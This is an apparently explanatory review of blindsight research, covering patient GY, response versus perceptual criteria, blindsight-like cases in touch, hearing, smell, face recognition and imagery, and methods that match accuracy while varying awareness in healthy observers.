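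Psychologists use the term criterion content for the feature of an experience on which a person bases an answer. Daniel Kahneman introduced it in a 1968 review of masking, in which a second shape makes a brief first shape hard to see. A person may detect the first shape by its clear outline, or only because the second shape seems to brighten or swell. Both cues can lead to the same score, but someone relying on the second will probably answer "no" when asked whether the first shape was visible. Phillips thinks the same thing happened in Lau and Passingham's experiments on relative blindsight in healthy people.

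He argues that the contents of GY's blind field are strange enough to have the same effect. In 2010 Alexander and Cowey asked GY and another patient, MS, to say which quarter of the visual field held a pattern. MS did well when the pattern had sharp edges but performed at chance when the edges were blurred. GY did better, though he too has trouble with patches that fade in gently. DB could tell an X from an O, but Weiskrantz found that he could not distinguish figures whose lines ran in matching directions, such as a straight-sided triangle and a curved-sided one. These patients seem to notice that something stands out or changes, without perceiving an object. If so, a patient who takes "Did you see anything?" to mean "Did you see an object?" can truthfully say no.

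Michel and Lau accept that such patients have some experience, but question whether it is an experience of the feature they report. If GY can say that a spot moved left, the degraded-vision hypothesis requires that he experienced it moving left. A vague feeling that something happened would not help him choose between left and right. The patient SL often reported a glimpse of stimuli that she then could not identify, so reports of awareness may be unrelated to the information behind a correct answer. In *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, Michel argues that sceptics often treat evidence that people were conscious of something as evidence that they were conscious of the feature they were judging.

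Phillips has part of an answer, because a vague feeling can carry information if it varies in strength. DB said "green" when the feeling was stronger, and GY said that red gave him the stronger feeling, so each could have sorted the two colours without seeing either. Similarly, someone who senses a spot appearing in one place and vanishing in another could work out its direction without seeing it travel. This explanation covers choices between two known options, which most blindsight experiments offer, but it has more trouble explaining how GY traced a curved path with his hand.

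Stoerig and Barth had GY match stimuli in his blind field to patterns in his sighted field, and the results support both sides. He found a moving pattern that looked like the moving bar in his blind field, so his experience of movement is probably visual in some sense. For still stimuli, he rejected every visible pattern as "simply visual", so any experience he has of them is less like sight than the faintest thing he can see.

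### Caution in answering and caution in seeing

Michel and Lau's main theoretical argument is that a high criterion need not mean reluctance to report. They distinguish a response criterion, how strong a signal must be before a person says "yes", from a perceptual criterion, how strong it must be before the person experiences anything. Cells that respond to elephants fire now and then in everyone's brain, but people don't see a faint elephant each time. Some activity in the visual system therefore produces no experience, and a damaged brain might need unusually strong activity to produce any. On this view, GY says "no" because he sees nothing, and his response criterion is high because his perceptual criterion is high.

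The standard analysis cannot tell a shift in perception from a shift in the policy on answering, because both change hits and false alarms in the same way. Separating them takes other evidence. Michel and Lau cite illusions that alter what people see but show up in the data as a shift of criterion, such as one where two beeps make a single flash look like two. In mice, researchers shifted the criterion by stimulating or suppressing V1 cells on randomly chosen presentations. The animals could not predict which presentations would be affected, so they could not have changed their policy to match. When perception shifts, people's confidence usually shifts with it, whereas changing the rewards for saying "yes" can alter their answers without altering their confidence.

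This makes a good case that perceptual criteria exist, but the last of these signs counts against GY having a high one. In the 2011 study, his reports of awareness dropped from 43 per cent in one visual field to 3 per cent in the other, but he placed high bets just as often. We would expect his confidence to stay the same if the difference lay in how he answered the question about awareness. Michel and Lau can reply that he based his bets on his track record, not on what he experienced at the time, which is plausible after decades of practice. But then his bets are not evidence about his experience either way.

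Phillips doubts that the distinction belongs in detection theory. He adds that even if it does, the wording of the question, the number of answers on offer and probably the patient's motivation all make patients report more awareness, and these seem to affect how patients answer. It is hard to see how changing "see" to "aware" could lower the amount of activity GY needs for an experience. Michel and Lau reply by asking what evidence would satisfy him. If every difference in criterion counts as a difference in answering, two conditions with equal sensitivity could never differ in awareness, whatever the brain was doing, and blindsight would be impossible by definition. Their own position needs a similar safeguard, because if researchers place the perceptual criterion wherever a patient's reports suggest, those reports can never turn out to be wrong.

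### What would decide the matter

Phillips still has to explain why GY's caution is selective. A stimulus's faintness, speed and position in the blind field affect how often he reports awareness of it, often without a matching change in accuracy. Michel and Lau cite experiments in which healthy people found it hard to keep separate criteria for stimuli in different places, or to change their criteria quickly. Phillips offers several reasons for GY to be cautious in general. GY has thought of himself as blind on the right since he was eight, and laboratories fly him around the world because he is supposed to see without awareness. He may also attribute a vague impression to his sighted side, where almost all his visual experience occurs. These reasons don't explain why he would be more cautious about one faint spot than about another that he judges equally well.

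Proponents of unconscious sight have to explain why so few patients show it. Of seven patients whom Antony Morland and colleagues tested with moving stimuli in 2004, only three could judge the movement, and all three reported awareness. Two others with V1 damage, GN and FB, almost always reported seeing what they detected, and Phillips estimates their criteria at only 0.3 and 0.4. Michel and Lau reply that blindsight is rare and that the exceptional cases are the ones worth explaining. That is reasonable, but the argument then relies heavily on GY, who has read the literature about himself.

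Those who believe blindsight is unconscious also cited how rarely patients respond to the blind field unprompted, but this is no longer a strong argument. TN, a man who lost V1 on both sides, walked down a corridor and avoided the obstacles without help. A high criterion would also make patients slow to act on a weak impression, not just slow to report it. And people don't act on much of what they consciously experience, such as the hum of a computer fan.

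A test that Megan Peters and Lau devised for healthy people, described by Brogaard and Gatzia, could be more informative. In each trial, the person judges which way a striped patch tilts in two intervals, one of which is actually blank. They then bet on the judgement they feel more confident about. Because they must choose between the two intervals, a general reluctance to say "yes" or to risk money cannot affect the bet. If someone judged the tilt correctly but bet on the blank as often as on the patch, their correct judgements would feel no different to them from blind guesses. When the researchers compared healthy people with an ideal observer, they found no sign of this.

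GY would be an interesting subject because he can already say which of two intervals held a black disc on almost every trial, so he has a signal that could guide his bets. If he bet on the right interval just as reliably, his confidence could draw on that signal, as the degraded-vision hypothesis implies. If he could name the interval that held the stimulus but felt no surer of his judgement there than in the blank one, it would be much harder to argue that he was merely slow to report what he saw.

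## Does anything like blindsight occur in touch, hearing or other senses?

If performance and awareness could also separate in other senses, GY's case would seem less like a fluke. Few cases outside vision match the best visual ones. To do so, a person has to discriminate between stimuli deliberately while denying any awareness of them, and researchers have to rule out mere reluctance to report and find the same result in more than one patient.

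### Touch

Signals from the skin cross to the opposite side of the brain and pass through the thalamus to the primary somatosensory cortex, or S1, a strip of the parietal lobe that is the counterpart of V1 for touch. In 1983 Jacques Paillard and colleagues described a woman who had lost all feeling on her right side after a stroke in the left parietal lobe. She did not notice even firm pressure on her right arm, but she could point to where she had been pressed. *Have I Been Touched?* quotes her puzzled remark, "I do not feel anything and yet I go there with my finger." The only scans were CT, which showed severe damage to S1 but could not rule out surviving islands of tissue. In later sessions she described steady pressure on her hand as an "event", much as patients with type 2 blindsight do. If she had felt such events earlier without mentioning them, she would have had poor touch rather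 than unconscious touch.

Some people who cannot feel a touch can still point to where it was, an ability researchers call blind touch or numbsense. In *Implicit processing of somaesthetic information* (1995), Yves Rossetti's team studied a man who had no feeling on his right side because of a lesion of the thalamus. He could not detect touches on his right arm, but he could point to the correct spot with his left hand. He failed when he had to mark the spot on a picture of an arm, or name it while pointing. The pattern was the same when he tried to locate his own numb fingertip. Rossetti's team concluded that he had lost the system that represents where a touch is, but kept one that works out how to move the hand there.

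A man who was only reluctant to report a faint sensation should have been able to use it to name the place, at least when guessing. His failure to name it is therefore evidence against cautious reporting, but a later case weakens that evidence. In *Feeling without localizing*, Have, Quesque and colleagues (2023) tested Mr. I, a doctor with damage to his left parietal lobe who felt every touch on his right arm but said he had no idea where it was. He pointed to the correct place on all 24 trials but named it correctly on only 15. So someone who is fully aware of being touched can still be better at pointing to the place than at naming it. Conversely, according to *The where of bodily awareness*, some people with nerve damage who have lost touch but not pain or temperature can say where on the hand a hot or painful stimulus is, yet cannot point to it with the other hand. The difference between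 pointing and naming seems to concern two ways of representing the body, and is by itself weak evidence about awareness. In *The Where and How of Touch*, a review of research on locating touches, Fuchs, Khoury and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that the conclusions depend on how researchers test the ability.

Other patients have succeeded on tests where they choose between answers, which are closer to the tests on GY. *Covert Processing of Information in Hemianesthesia* (Brochier, 1994) describes a 69-year-old woman with a lesion of S1 who controlled her numb arm surprisingly well. In forced-choice tests she did better than chance at detecting a touch and at judging whether it was moving, but she could not tell which way it moved or recognise letters.

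*Numbsense of shape, texture, and objects after left parietal infarction* (Hanada, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of a 76-year-old farmer whose stroke had damaged the lower part of the strip containing S1 and, just below it, the secondary somatosensory cortex, or S2. The table gives his scores for the right arm and hand. He scored perfectly on all of these tests on his left side.

| Question | Correct without a forced choice | Correct when forced to choose | Expected from guessing |
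| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was he touched with a brush? | 0 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 15 |
| Was he pricked with a pin? | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 15 |
| Which of six solid shapes was it? | 0 of 42 | 18 of 42 | 7 |
| Which of six materials was it? | 0 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 7 |
| Which of six everyday objects was it? | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 5 |

He insisted that everything he touched felt the same, and could not say whether a file or a sheet of aluminium was rough or slippery. He had no sense of when he was right. Unlike Paillard's patient, he could not point to where he had been touched.

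This is the widest range of abilities in any numbsense case, but he had other cues. He could still feel size and weight, so Hanada and colleagues used shapes of nearly equal weight and volume. But shapes of equal volume still differ in width. A sphere of 20 cubic centimetres is about 34 millimetres across and a cube about 27, and he could feel a difference of 5 millimetres between squares of leather. His sense of vibration was also nearly normal, and a finger rubbing a file vibrates more than one rubbing felt. He may have chosen well by using weak conscious cues that he did not think of as feeling a shape or texture. The touched-or-not test does not rule out weak sensation either, because it is really a yes/no test, so reluctance to say "touched" could have lowered his score.

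Numbness can also have a cause outside the sensory pathway. *Hemianesthesia, sensory neglect, and defective access to conscious experience* (Bottini, 1991) describes a patient who neglected the left side of space after a stroke and did not report touches on the left hand, although the body reacted to them automatically. Bottini attributed the numbness at least partly to inattention.

### Numbing healthy people

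Because patients are so rare, Ro and Koenig (2021) tried to produce numbsense in 12 healthy people in *Unconscious Touch Perception After Disruption of the Primary Somatosensory Cortex*. They disrupted S1 with a magnetic pulse to the head and, on half the trials, gave a faint electric shock to the left index or ring finger 40 milliseconds later. Participants said whether they had felt anything and then which finger it was, guessing if necessary. They missed 56 per cent of the shocks after a pulse and 19 per cent without one. When they missed a shock after a pulse, they still picked the right finger more often than chance. Ten of the 12 picked correctly more than half the time, though only four did so reliably when analysed alone. In four people who were retested, a pulse 5 centimetres further back did not dull the sense of touch.

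This is the only numbsense study here that measured how cautiously participants responded. The pulse lowered sensitivity (d′) and did not significantly change the response criterion (c), so added caution does not explain the missed shocks. But a signal too weak for a "yes" can still favour one finger over the other, and participants located missed shocks better than chance even without a pulse. Ro and Koenig think this ability has different causes with and without a pulse, because accuracy fell less from felt to unfelt shocks when there was a pulse. Comparing detection of the shock in yes/no and two-interval forced-choice tests, as Azzopardi and Cowey did with GY, would be a stronger check.

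### Hearing

Damage to the primary auditory cortex on both sides can cause cortical deafness, in which a person hears nothing although the ears work. It is rare because it takes two matching injuries, often two strokes. *Stroke-Associated Cortical Deafness*, a systematic review from 2021, calls the evidence on stroke cases extremely sparse. Many patients also recover some hearing. According to *Preservation of Auditory P300-Like Potentials in Cortical Deafness*, relatives sometimes notice these patients reacting to everyday sounds that they deny hearing.

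Garde and Cowey named the hearing counterpart of blindsight in *Deaf hearing* (2000). Their patient had lesions in both temporal lobes and in the pons, part of the brainstem. When asked in writing, she denied hearing anything, and she could not deliberately detect, locate or identify sounds, but she turned her head towards them. After Garde and Cowey drew her attention to these movements, she began to succeed in forced-choice tests. She eventually became confident at detecting and locating sounds, but she never recognised what they were.

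Her case does not clearly match type 1 blindsight at any stage. While she denied all hearing, she could not deliberately discriminate between sounds, and by the time she could do this well, she was confident. Her case does illustrate Cowey's suggestion about vision, that patients can learn to interpret their own reflexes. She may have come to hear a little, or to treat a turn of her head as a sign that there had been a sound.

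Most of the newer evidence is of a different kind. In *An unperceived acoustic stimulus decreases reaction time to visual information*, Carlsen, Maslovat and Kaga (2020) asked a man with cortical deafness to bend his wrist back as soon as a light came on. When a sound accompanied the light, he reacted about 100 milliseconds faster, although he reported hearing nothing. A sound of 80 decibels helped as much as one of 120. His brainstem still responded normally to sound, which presumably explains the effect. A faster reaction shows much less than an ability to choose between answers, since the sound could add to the brain's readiness to move without giving the man any information about the sound. The same is true of the brain response found in the cortically deaf patient, which resembled the P300, a wave that normally follows a surprising or important stimulus.

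Brogaard, Marlow and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deaf hearing* that a patient could implicitly discriminate between sounds. But the patient had mixed hearing loss, which usually means damage to the ear, so the case is only loosely comparable to losing V1.

### Smell

People can be influenced by an odour they are unaware of, such as a trace of lavender. Researchers have studied this "blind smell" in healthy people by using odours too weak to notice. *The olfactory system as the gateway to the neural correlates of consciousness* argues that smell suits this research because smelling nothing doesn't feel like anything, whereas a person in a dark room still sees black.

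Showing that a smell influences people doesn't show that they can use it to make a deliberate choice, though, and brain activity is even weaker evidence of that ability. *Brain responses to odor mixtures with sub-threshold components* (Hummel, Olgun and colleagues, 2013) reports a test with ambroxan, a scent that only half the participants could smell at the chosen strength. Neither half could tell a complex mixture containing ambroxan from the same mixture without it. Yet the half who could smell ambroxan alone showed stronger activity in brain areas that process smell. Their brains registered a difference that they could not use, which is nearly the opposite of what GY does when he picks the right interval.

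Researchers also disagree about whether people experience odours they don't notice. In *Smelling phenomenal*, Young (2014) argues that smells can have a felt quality without the person being aware of them, citing the effect of unnoticed odours on people's choice of partners and friends. On this view, blind smell would involve experience that the person lacks access to, rather than processing without any experience. The odours' effects fit either interpretation, so they cannot show which is right.

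### Faces that patients cannot recognise

People with prosopagnosia, usually caused by damage towards the back and underside of the brain, see faces consciously but cannot recognise familiar ones, sometimes including their own. In the 1980s researchers found that some patients reacted to familiar faces anyway. The electrical conductance of their skin changed when they saw one, a sign of slight sweating, and they learned to pair faces with names faster when the names were correct. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, damage low in the frontal lobes can produce the reverse, recognition without the skin response. More recently, *Face Recognition Deficits in a Patient With Alzheimer's Disease* reported brain waves suggesting covert recognition in a woman who could not identify the faces.

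None of these tests asks the patient to guess who the person is, so covert recognition lacks the deliberate answers that made blindsight surprising. But the dispute about what causes covert recognition is very similar to the one about GY. Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton (2024), in *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images*, describe two kinds of explanation, one in which the face system is intact but cut off from awareness, and another in which it is damaged and its output is too weak to produce recognition.

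Some patients can be helped to recognise faces, which favours the second explanation. A patient called PV could not name any of eight faces until researchers told her that the people all had the same profession. She then saw that they were politicians and named seven, the first faces she had recognised in 15 years. When she was shown the faces one at a time afterwards, she recognised none. Pitcher and colleagues got a similar result with Herschel, a man who had had two strokes, by showing him six photographs of the same person together. In the first session, he could not recognise six of ten famous people from any single photograph. He identified three of those six, including King Charles and Paul McCartney, when he saw the photographs as a group, and he never claimed to know a stranger.

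Weak signals that add up would explain this. If the noise in each photograph were independent, pooling six would multiply sensitivity by √6, or about 2.4, enough to raise a faint signal above a threshold it could not reach with one photograph. If recognition and awareness were completely disconnected, it is not obvious how extra photographs would help.

### Mental images that people do not report

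About 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, the inability to call up mental images at will. In *Unconscious mental imagery*, Nanay (2020) proposes that at least some of them have unconscious imagery. In many imagery experiments, researchers never ask people what they experience, and he notes that conscious and unconscious imagery differ little in behaviour or brain activity. *Beyond self-report* directly compares aphantasia with blindsight, and points out that people with aphantasia show very few cognitive deficits.

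Someone who does well on a task may have relied on words or a sense of spatial layout rather than an image. Tests that try to detect the image itself count against the proposal that people with aphantasia have unconscious images. *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* cites an objective measure of how strongly imagery affects vision, on which people with aphantasia differ starkly from others, and concludes that they lack images. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* reports that they also react less than others to frightening stories, but not less to frightening pictures. If unconscious images had the effects that images usually have, the stories should frighten them as much as anyone.

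The comparison with blindsight also has a more basic problem. An experimenter knows whether a disc appeared in GY's blind field and can mark his answer right or wrong, but nobody can check in this way whether a person has a mental image that they deny having.

### What these cases mean for theories tied to V1

Touch is the only sense other than vision in which several patients have responded deliberately and accurately to stimuli they said they could not feel. However, these patients had different injuries and kept different abilities, and no patient study measured sensitivity to the stimuli separately from caution about reporting them. The pattern may be general, but the evidence so far comes from single cases.

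Blindsight-like effects in other senses matter because some theories give V1 a special role in visual awareness, for instance by requiring later areas to send signals back to it. If losing S1 or the auditory cortex had the same effect as losing V1, the explanation could not be specific to vision. Each sense might instead need its own primary cortex for awareness, as Ro and Koenig conclude. *Conscious Tactile Perception Depends on Early Processing in Primary Somatosensory Cortex* (Gwynne and Tamè, 2026) adds some support. Magnetic pulses to S1 made people less sensitive to a faint touch when delivered 25 or 75 milliseconds after it, but not 130 milliseconds after.

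A pulse to S1 also disturbs the signals S1 sends to other areas, so these studies cannot show whether awareness depends on S1 itself or on an area that receives its signals. The patients suggest that it depends on a receiving area. An electric pulse to the wrist of Hanada's farmer produced a normal early response over S1, yet he felt almost nothing. The same test on Mr. I produced no such response on the damaged side, yet he felt every touch. Some of his S1 may have survived, and he had had three years to recover, but the two cases are hard to reconcile with any theory that felt touch arises in S1. S2, which the farmer's stroke damaged, is a better candidate for where it arises. *Neural basis of somatosensory target detection independent of uncertainty, relevance, and reports* found that activity in S2 was the best sign of whether people had felt a pulse to the wrist.

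One patient with extensive damage to the auditory cortex on both sides, including the primary areas, consciously heard sounds start and stop, but only when listening for them. People with the Riddoch phenomenon consciously see movement despite losing the primary visual cortex (V1). So in sight, touch and hearing, some awareness may survive the loss of most or all of the primary cortex. A theory that ties awareness strictly to the first cortical stage would have to explain these patients as well as those who feel, hear or see nothing. Theories that place awareness later, including higher-order theories, can allow for both, but they must still explain why losing the first stage so often removes awareness.

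## How is relative blindsight produced in healthy people?

Patients like GY are rare, and their injuries affect much besides awareness. Researchers who want to know what the brain does when a person becomes aware of something would therefore rather study healthy people. The obvious method is to show someone a faint stimulus many times in a brain scanner and compare the trials on which they saw it with those on which they missed it.

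Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco, in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, illustrate the problem with comparing cases where a stimulus is noticed with cases where it isn't. Two friends are driving along a badly lit road, and only one notices a branch in the lane. That friend could also say where it lay, tell it from a snake and steer round it. A difference between their brains might therefore come from taking in more information about the branch rather than from the experience of seeing it. To separate the two, researchers need conditions in which people perceive equally well but differ in awareness. They adjust the stimuli until accuracy is equal, which is called performance matching. Any remaining difference in reported awareness is relative blindsight.

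Accuracy has to be equal across all the trials, including those people got wrong. Comparing only correct trials doesn't work, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a person choosing between two shapes is right on 90 of 100 trials when they report seeing the shape and on 60 of 100 when they don't. If they either recognise the shape or guess, 10 of the 90 correct answers are lucky guesses, compared with 40 of the 60, so the comparison would mostly be between recognition and luck. Morales and colleagues add that correcting for the guessing rate does not solve the problem either.

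### The search for full blindsight

The ideal pair of conditions would include one with no awareness. In 1995 Kolb and Braun reported producing such a condition in people with normal sight. They made part of a display differ from its surroundings, then hid the difference by laying a second, opposing texture over the first. In one version the two textures moved in opposite directions. In another, each eye saw lines at right angles to those shown to the other eye. People could reliably find the odd region, but neither their own reports nor an objective measure showed that they were conscious of it. Awareness stayed poor even when the display lasted a second, although people's visual systems began to pick up the difference after about 60 milliseconds.

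Morgan, Mason and Solomon tried to repeat the result in 1997 and failed, according to Knotts's doctoral dissertation, *On objective and subjective visual perception* (2019). Other claims of unconscious perception in healthy people relied on participants saying that they had not seen the stimulus, but they may have seen it weakly and been reluctant to say so.

Peters and Lau's betting test avoids that problem by making people choose which of two intervals to bet on, one of which is secretly blank. In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (2015), people needed a stronger patch to bet on the right interval 75 per cent of the time than to judge its tilt correctly 75 per cent of the time. This gap is not in itself evidence of unconscious perception. Even someone with perfect insight would show it, because noise in the blank interval sometimes looks more convincing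 than a faint patch. In a simple model with equal noise in both intervals, an ideal observer who judges the tilt correctly on 75 per cent of trials bets on the right interval on only 57 per cent. The participants' bets were close to ideal, so Peters and Lau concluded that people could not judge the tilt without some awareness of it.

One objection was that the masks in this test might disrupt vision too early for any unconscious perception to survive. Knotts therefore tried continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing coloured patterns in one eye hide an image shown to the other. In his first experiment, 20 people judged the tilt of two gratings (patches of stripes), one hidden by masks and the other by flash suppression, and chose the judgement they felt surer of. If flash suppression let more unconscious information through, people should have been more accurate with it at the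 same level of confidence. Knotts found no such difference in this experiment or two variations on it. In a fourth experiment he brought back the blank interval and again found no evidence of judgement without awareness. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* (2020) reports the same negative result for emotional expressions.

Researchers still disagree about how much unconscious perception healthy people have. In a 2021 experiment, *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, people varied considerably in how well they could tell apart faces and houses that they reported not seeing. The experimenters adjusted the mask for each person, but relied on that person's report to decide whether a picture was invisible. The review *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) notes that several earlier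 cases of unconscious perception disappeared when participants could rate their awareness on a graded scale.

### One shape, one mask and two questions

Relative blindsight avoids part of this difficulty because researchers don't have to prove that awareness is zero. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham introduced it in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006). On each trial, a white square or diamond flashed at the centre of a black screen. A larger shape followed, with inner edges that ran alongside the target's edges without covering it. Participants said whether the target was a square or a diamond, then whether they had seen it or guessed.

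The strength of metacontrast masking depends on the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), the time between the start of the target and the start of the mask. People identify the target easily when the SOA is very short or very long and do worst in between, so a graph of accuracy against SOA is U-shaped. Masking is usually strongest at SOAs of about 20 to 100 milliseconds (*Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli*, 2025).

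Lau and Passingham used the U shape to match performance. A horizontal line drawn across a U meets it twice, so two different SOAs should give the same accuracy. They measured accuracy over a wide range of SOAs and picked 33 and 100 milliseconds, one on each side of the dip. Participants told squares from diamonds about equally well at both, but at 33 milliseconds they were significantly more likely to say they had guessed. Lau and Passingham interpreted this as relative blindsight at the shorter SOA. The target and the mask were the same in both conditions, and only the delay between them differed, by 67 milliseconds. They also scanned participants' brains to see what accompanied the extra "seen" reports.

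Jannati and Di Lollo (2012) repeated the behavioural result in another laboratory, in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*. They tested 30 students at eight SOAs from 0 to 126 milliseconds, with 84 trials at each, using a 35-millisecond target and a 50-millisecond mask. Accuracy was about the same at SOAs of 35 and 105 milliseconds, but the students reported seeing the target significantly less often at 35. Judging from the test statistics, the average size of this effect was a little over half its standard deviation across students. If the effect was normally distributed, about three students in ten would have shown no effect or the opposite one. The effect therefore seems real but not universal. Jannati and Di Lollo argue that people used different cues at the two SOAs.

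The design also differs from blindsight in patients, because awareness was only partial at both SOAs. Lau and Passingham compared lower with higher awareness, whereas GY's most striking results come from comparing some awareness with none. They chose a relative difference because attempts to show full blindsight in healthy people had proved controversial, according to MindBlog's *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006), which reproduces passages from the paper.

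### Raising signal and noise together

With metacontrast masking, researchers have to find two points on the masking curve where accuracy is the same but awareness differs. Signal detection theory suggests a way to create such conditions deliberately. Accuracy depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise, whereas confidence often depends on the absolute strength of the evidence. If researchers raise signal and noise together, accuracy should stay the same while confidence rises.

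Morales and colleagues give the example of a person judging whether a grating tilts left or right. Suppose the brain sums up the evidence on each trial as a single number, negative for left and positive for right. The person answers "right" when the number is above 0 and "left" when it is below 0, and is highly confident when it is above 2 or below −2. In condition A, left-tilted gratings produce an average of −1 and right-tilted ones an average of +1, with a standard deviation of 1. In condition B, the averages are −2 and +2, and the standard deviation is 2. The person applies the same rules in both conditions.

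In condition A, the average evidence for a right-tilted grating is one standard deviation above the boundary at 0, so the person answers correctly on 84 per cent of trials. In condition B the average is 2 units above the boundary, but the standard deviation is also 2, so accuracy is again 84 per cent. Sensitivity (d′) is 2 in both conditions. High confidence, which requires evidence above 2 or below −2, is much more common in condition B. In condition A, 2 is one standard deviation above the average, so the evidence passes it on about 16 per cent of trials. In condition B the average is itself 2, so the evidence passes it on half of all trials. On another 2 per cent the evidence falls below −2, and the person is confident but wrong.

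| | Condition A | Condition B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average evidence | −1 or +1 | −2 or +2 |
| Spread | 1 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 84% | 84% |
| High-confidence answers | 16% | 52% |
| Correct when highly confident | 99% | 96% |
| Correct when less confident | 81% | 72% |

People are more confident in condition B but no more accurate. An ideal observer would notice that the evidence was noisier there and report high confidence only when it passed 4 or −4, which would bring high-confidence answers back to 16 per cent. People tend not to make this adjustment, especially when the experimenter mixes the two conditions at random, because they find it hard to change their criteria from one trial to the next. So confidence can differ even if no one adopts a more cautious policy for condition A. However, the model predicts only ratings, and its predictions would be the same whether the gratings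 in condition B looked clearer or people simply failed to allow for the noise.

In 2011 Rahnev and colleagues used a model of this kind to explain why changes in attention could alter reported awareness while accuracy stayed the same. Knotts discusses a related effect called subjective inflation, in which people rate things at the edge of vision, or things they barely attend to, as clearer than their accuracy warrants.

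Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*, tested this method directly. Fifteen people saw a tilted grating buried in random black and white dots for 33 milliseconds, judged its tilt and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers adjusted the grating's contrast for each person to aim for about 79 per cent accuracy, then halved the contrast of both the grating and the noise for a second condition. Confidence was reliably higher at the higher contrast, but d′ was not. In a comparison of hypotheses, no difference in d′ was about nine times as likely as a difference of the size found in an earlier experiment.

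Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau had tried the same idea with moving dots in *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?* (2015), but accuracy was harder to match. Some of the dots moved together to the left or right and the rest moved at random. Halving the number of both kinds lowered confidence, but also accuracy. To match the conditions, the researchers dropped the five of 19 participants whose accuracy had changed most. For the other 14, average confidence was 2.44 with more dots and 2.40 with fewer, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Dropping people after seeing their results can also produce a match that is partly luck. This experiment is much weaker evidence than Samaha's, in which the two conditions matched without exclusions.

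### Confidence follows the chosen answer

Another method uses a bias in how people judge their own decisions. Suppose the evidence is 3 for "left" and 2 for "right" on one trial, and 6 and 5 on another. The difference is the same, so with equal noise the choice is equally hard. People still tend to be surer on the second trial, because they base their confidence mostly on the evidence for the answer they chose and give little weight to the evidence against it. Samaha and Denison (2022) call this the positive evidence bias and list a dozen studies that point to it.

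Koizumi and colleagues used the bias in an experiment on 24 students. Each stimulus combined two gratings tilted in opposite directions, one stronger than the other, with noise on top. The students reported the tilt of the stronger grating, which supplied the positive evidence, while the weaker one supplied evidence for the wrong answer. The weaker grating had 35 per cent of the contrast of the stronger in one condition and 70 per cent in the other. Because the task is harder when the two gratings are closer in contrast, the researchers adjusted the strength of the stronger grating relative to the noise in each condition until each student was right about 84 per cent of the time. Total contrast was the same in both conditions, with the extra contrast in the gratings replacing some of the noise.

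Average confidence was 2.42 out of 4 when both gratings were strong and 2.17 when both were weak. Average d′ did not differ, although the match was less exact within easy and difficult trials considered separately. In a further experiment with these gratings, d′ matched on easy trials but not on difficult ones. This method can therefore separate confidence from accuracy, but the difference in confidence is only a quarter of a point on a four-point scale, and researchers have to check every time that accuracy is matched.

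Koizumi's team then used the gratings to test whether confidence helps people control their actions. Students had to press a key for one tilt and hold back for the other. They did this no better with the gratings they felt surer of, though they were more inclined to press. They also did no better overall with these gratings when the tilt determined which of two tasks to do next. Samaha and colleagues tested memory because, according to some theories, information has to be conscious before a person can keep it in mind. Participants saw either one or three gratings, and seven seconds later compared the tilt of one of them with that of a clear grating. Their memory was no better for the stronger gratings.

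Morales and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these negative results. Confidence in Koizumi's experiments stayed in the middle of the scale, and a change from 2.2 to 2.4 may be too small to affect anything else. Awareness might matter more at the level where it first appears, or only when it is very strong.

### Is confidence the same as seeing?

The newer methods mostly change how confident people are in their answers, whereas Lau and Passingham asked whether people had seen the target. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* (2021) cites experiments in which most people became confident that their answer was right at a stimulus strength too low for them to report seeing anything. In other experiments, people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, even on trials when they reported not seeing the stimulus. A method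 that raises confidence may therefore leave visual experience unchanged, and neither Koizumi's nor Samaha's team asked participants what they had seen.

*Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* (2022) measured reported visibility during the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets that appear close together in a rapid stream of images. Participants freely recalled the second target, which seems more likely to need consciousness than choosing between two options, and rated how visible it had been. Accuracy and visibility depended differently on the gap between the targets. At short gaps, visibility seemed to drop overall, and ratings became a poorer guide to whether recall was correct. Reluctance to report seeing could explain the result only if it affected short gaps and not long ones, even though the gaps varied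 within each block of trials.

Researchers have also matched accuracy to compare two ways of making something hard to see. In *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* (2025), 30 people looked for an illusory triangle, a shape that seems to be there because the figures around it suggest its corners. The experimenters hid the triangle with either a mask or an attentional blink, and adjusted the mask's contrast until people were equally accurate in both conditions. Metacognitive sensitivity also matched, so this is not relative blindsight, but the design lets the researchers compare how weak input and distracted attention affect the brain without a difference in accuracy confounding the comparison.

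### What stays unmatched

Equal accuracy on one task does not guarantee equal perception in other respects. Samaha's participants answered about 30 milliseconds faster when the gratings were stronger. The two conditions may also differ on tasks that the experiment did not include. Suppose the person in the worked example has to detect a grating, and says "yes" whenever the evidence is above 2 or below −2. If the evidence on blank trials averages 0 with a spread of 1, the person will say "yes" to about 5 per cent of blanks, 16 per cent of the gratings in condition A and 52 per cent of those in condition B. The gratings in condition B are much easier to detect, even though the two kinds are equally easy to classify as left or right. A brain scan that compared the two conditions might therefore pick up a difference in detection and not in awareness.

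The stimuli have to differ physically between the conditions, or awareness would not change. Raising signal and noise together makes the whole stimulus stronger. Opposing gratings keep total contrast equal but may make people feel inclined towards two answers at once, and that conflict could itself produce brain activity. Metacontrast masking has the smallest physical difference of these designs because it needs only a small change in timing, but even that changes how the target and mask interact.

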